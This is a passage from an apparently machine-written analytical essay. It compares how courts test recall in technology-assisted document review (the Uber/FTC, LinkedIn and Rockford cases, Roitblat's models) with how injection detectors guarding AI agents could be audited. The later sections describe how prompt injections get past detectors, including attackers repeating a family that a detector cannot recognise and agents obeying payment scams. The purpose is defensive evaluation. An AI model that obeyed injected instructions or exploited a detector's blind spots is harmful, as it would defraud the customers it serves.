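Other courts have put the burden on the party that searched. Hunton explains that in the Rockford case that party had to show its inquiry was reasonable, and that a random sample was one way to do so. In *LKQ v. Kia* (2023), which Sidley also summarises, an Illinois judge took the stricter view and refused an inquiry into how the defendants had collected documents because the plaintiff had not shown a "specific and material failure". Berman and colleagues describe the rulings on disclosure as split and expect them to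 stay split where the parties have no agreement.

The day after the LinkedIn ruling, a third judge in the same district took a middle course in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, as eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports. Uber had handed over about 18,000 documents and said this was a quarter of the total. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found the implied total of 72,000 "shockingly low". Uber replied that the estimate left out Slack messages and that the total would be around 156,000. Its reviewers had marked about 10% of documents as relevant. Uber attributed this rate to broad search terms, while the FTC attributed it to overly strict reviewers.

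Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Uber to hand over 300 documents, drawn at random from those its reviewers had marked irrelevant when they first trained the software. He wrote that there was "no real way to answer" the question before him "without data". He refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% because the deadline was 11 days away.

A sample of 300 documents that the reviewers marked as irrelevant could settle that argument. If 5% of the documents they marked this way were actually relevant, the sample would contain about 15 relevant ones, enough to reveal the problem. For every 100 documents the reviewers correctly marked as relevant, they would have missed another 45 relevant ones, so their recall would be 69%. In the running example, a sample of 300 passed inputs would almost certainly contain no injections, whether or not the company had something to hide.

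The FTC's success also shows that a challenger has some ways to contest a review without the sample. The FTC used the total Uber had announced and the share the reviewers had accepted. O2COOL proposed a search term that turned up 28 missed documents. A party may also have a copy of a message that its opponent failed to produce.

The usual defence of the LinkedIn position is a reasonable objection to an open-ended audit, but a weaker one to disclosing a number. It holds that disclosure is costly because every figure a party discloses can start a new dispute about how the party got it, which distracts from the lawsuit itself. Toal and colleagues add that a party generally knows best how to search its own files, so courts should not second-guess it without a concrete sign of failure. But LinkedIn's reviewers were already checking samples, so reporting the results would have cost little. In Rockford,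 the judge rejected an argument about cost because nobody had supported it with evidence.

Lawyers also object that disclosure would reveal their thinking. American law generally lets them withhold work product, the material they prepare for a case, from the other side. Berman and colleagues advise treating the prompts for an AI review as work product, because they can contain detailed instructions about what matters in the case. Uber made a similar claim about its reviewers' decisions. Judge Hixson answered that if marking a document as irrelevant revealed a lawyer's thinking, so would marking it as relevant, and nobody could ever produce a document.

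The Rockford opinion also mentions that an opponent might use unrelated documents to prepare other lawsuits, though the defendants had not raised this concern. The risk is a reason to withhold the sampled documents or restrict their use, but it hardly justifies withholding the number of relevant ones, since reporting that two of 2,397 documents were relevant reveals almost nothing about any of them.

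A company with an injection detector has stronger reasons for secrecy than a litigant, because the inputs its detector passes include private mail, and a missed injection shows how to get past the detector. But with the company's permission, its customers can plant their own injections and count how many the detector flags. A party to a lawsuit can't test a review by slipping relevant documents into its opponent's files. The customers' test gives direct evidence of misses without exposing anyone's mail, though only for attacks the customers think of.

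### Whether missed documents contain anything new

Courts may tolerate missed documents more easily if those documents only repeat what the parties already have. Herbert Roitblat, who studies document search, has tried to quantify this. He argues that the parties to a lawsuit need information rather than documents, and that the same information usually appears in many documents. A review that misses 20% of the relevant documents may therefore find all the facts.

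His model, which Roitblat (2020) sets out in *FOMO*, takes a topic that appears in none of the n₁ relevant documents that the review found. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the 95% upper bound p on how common the topic is among relevant documents satisfies

(1 − p)^n₁ = 0.05.

If the topic is that common, the chance that it appears at least once among the n₂ relevant documents that the review missed is

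1 − (1 − p)^n₂.

Suppose the review found 100,000 relevant documents and missed 25,000, for a recall of 80%. Then p is about one in 33,000, and the second formula gives 52.7%. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (Roitblat, 2022) multiplies this by the 5% chance that such a topic would appear in none of the 100,000 documents, to get 2.6%. The second column below shows the paper's results for lower recall. The third column shows a separate calculation for a fact that appears in only one relevant document, assuming the review is equally likely to find each relevant document.

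| Recall | Roitblat's chance of a new topic among the missed documents | Chance of missing a fact that appears in one document |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.6% | 20% |
| 70% | 3.6% | 30% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 40% |
| 50% | 4.75% | 50% |

The second column is less reassuring than it looks, because each figure is 5% multiplied by a probability and so can't exceed 5%, even if recall is 1%. Each figure also applies only to a topic exactly as common as the upper bound. At a recall of 80%, a topic half as common has a 7% chance of appearing among the missed documents but not the found ones. Large cases may also depend on many rare facts. If ten facts each appear in a single document, a review with a recall of 80% has an 89% chance of missing at least one.

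Roitblat also tested the idea on two sets of data. The first contained 1,676 short messages expressing prejudice, which software had sorted into 100 topics. A classifier with a recall of 81% missed 318 of the messages, but the ones it found covered all 100 topics. A second classifier, which chose its training messages the way many legal reviews do, gave the same result. The other set contained almost 12 million web pages in 64 categories. Roitblat shuffled the pages 2,000 times and counted how many he had to go through to find at least one from every category. In 95% of the shuffles, 18.4% of the pages were enough.

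The rarest topic in the messages had about four examples, and the rarest web category had about 17 pages. If a classifier finds 81% of messages and its errors are random, it will miss all four examples of a topic only about once in 770 times. The tests therefore support Roitblat for broad topics that recur, but provide little evidence about a fact that appears in one email.

Lawyers often ask Roitblat about the "smoking gun", the one document that could decide a case. He replies that such a document should be no harder to find than others, and that looking for it among the missed documents is like buying a lottery ticket. He also takes Blair and Maron's experiment as a sign that low recall can be sufficient, since the lawyers in it were satisfied after finding only 20% of the relevant documents. But they thought they had found at least 75%, so their satisfaction doesn't show that they had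 all the information they needed.

Part of the argument carries over to injections if we treat attack families as topics. A detector that catches 80% of injections will probably catch at least one from each common family. A security team can then learn how most attackers work by studying the caught injections, even though it never sees the other 20%.

The argument doesn't apply to the damage that injections do. A court learns nothing new from a second copy of an email, but an agent that obeys a second copy of a payment scam can lose a second payment. If the agent in the running example had only a 6% chance of obeying each of the 20 injections that the detector missed, independently of the others, there would still be a 71% chance that at least one succeeded.

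The model also depends on misses being random. If the detector had an independent 20% chance of missing each injection, all ten injections in a family would get through about once in ten million times. But a detector that can't recognise that family misses all ten every time, and its overall recall can still be 80%. Attackers make this more likely because they look for a method that works and then repeat it. A smoking-gun email may be no harder to find than any other, since its author probably wasn't thinking about review software, whereas someone writing an injection often has good reason to think about the detector.

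### What carries over to injection detectors

Written agreements made in advance are the most useful practice to borrow. The LinkedIn subscribers were bound by an order that required almost no disclosure, and the FTC asked for higher recall when it was too late to change course. Before a test, a company and its customer could agree on what counts as an injection, which inputs the test covers, how many the reviewers will read, and what happens if the detector fails. They should set a target for recall and a limit on false alarms, since a limit on elusion would be meaningless. The Cerebras provisions on model versions, excluded material and later changes would also suit a detector. The customer should keep any prompts and thresholds confidential, because an attacker could use them.

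A company can also disclose counts, like those in the example certificate, without revealing anyone's mail or the text of any attack. The customer could then recalculate every percentage, as the airline passengers did. The counts will still be wrong if the company invents them or its reviewers overlook injections, so someone outside the company has to be able to check the underlying inputs.

In complicated cases, courts give that job to a special master. Grossman had this role in the Broiler Chicken litigation, and Favro in the dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL. O2COOL had seven days to challenge the elusion test and raised no objection. Favro raised the matter himself a month after the test, and the search that followed found the 28 missed documents. When Deal Genius refused to run another search, he had it report the number of results before he ruled. There were 50 documents, so it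 was hard to argue that reading them would be a burden.

A neutral referee could do similar work for a detector by reading a sample of private inputs that the customer must not see, judging the borderline cases without knowing what the detector had decided, and confirming that the company had not discarded an earlier failed test. A court can appoint a special master and enforce the resulting orders, but a company and its customer would have to write the referee's powers into their contract. They should choose the referee together, because a referee whom the company alone chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

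The recall that litigants accept is not a suitable target for injection detectors. United agreed to a minimum of 75% and promised to aim higher, Uber's target was 75%, and under the Broiler Chicken order, 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review. These figures are tolerable in a lawsuit because missed documents often repeat others, witnesses can fill some of the gaps, and further searching costs money that the dispute may not justify. A detector with 75% recall lets one attack in four reach the agent, and attackers can try again after a failed attempt.

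The principle of proportionality is more useful than the number. In Rockford, the judge thought the stakes justified a sample because the claims could have led to enormous damages. By the same reasoning, the evidence a customer demands should depend on what the agent can do. A recall of 75% might be acceptable for an agent that only summarises public web pages for a person to read. If an agent can make payments from the customer's bank account, the customer would do better to insist on limits to those payments than to negotiate for a few more percentage points of recall.
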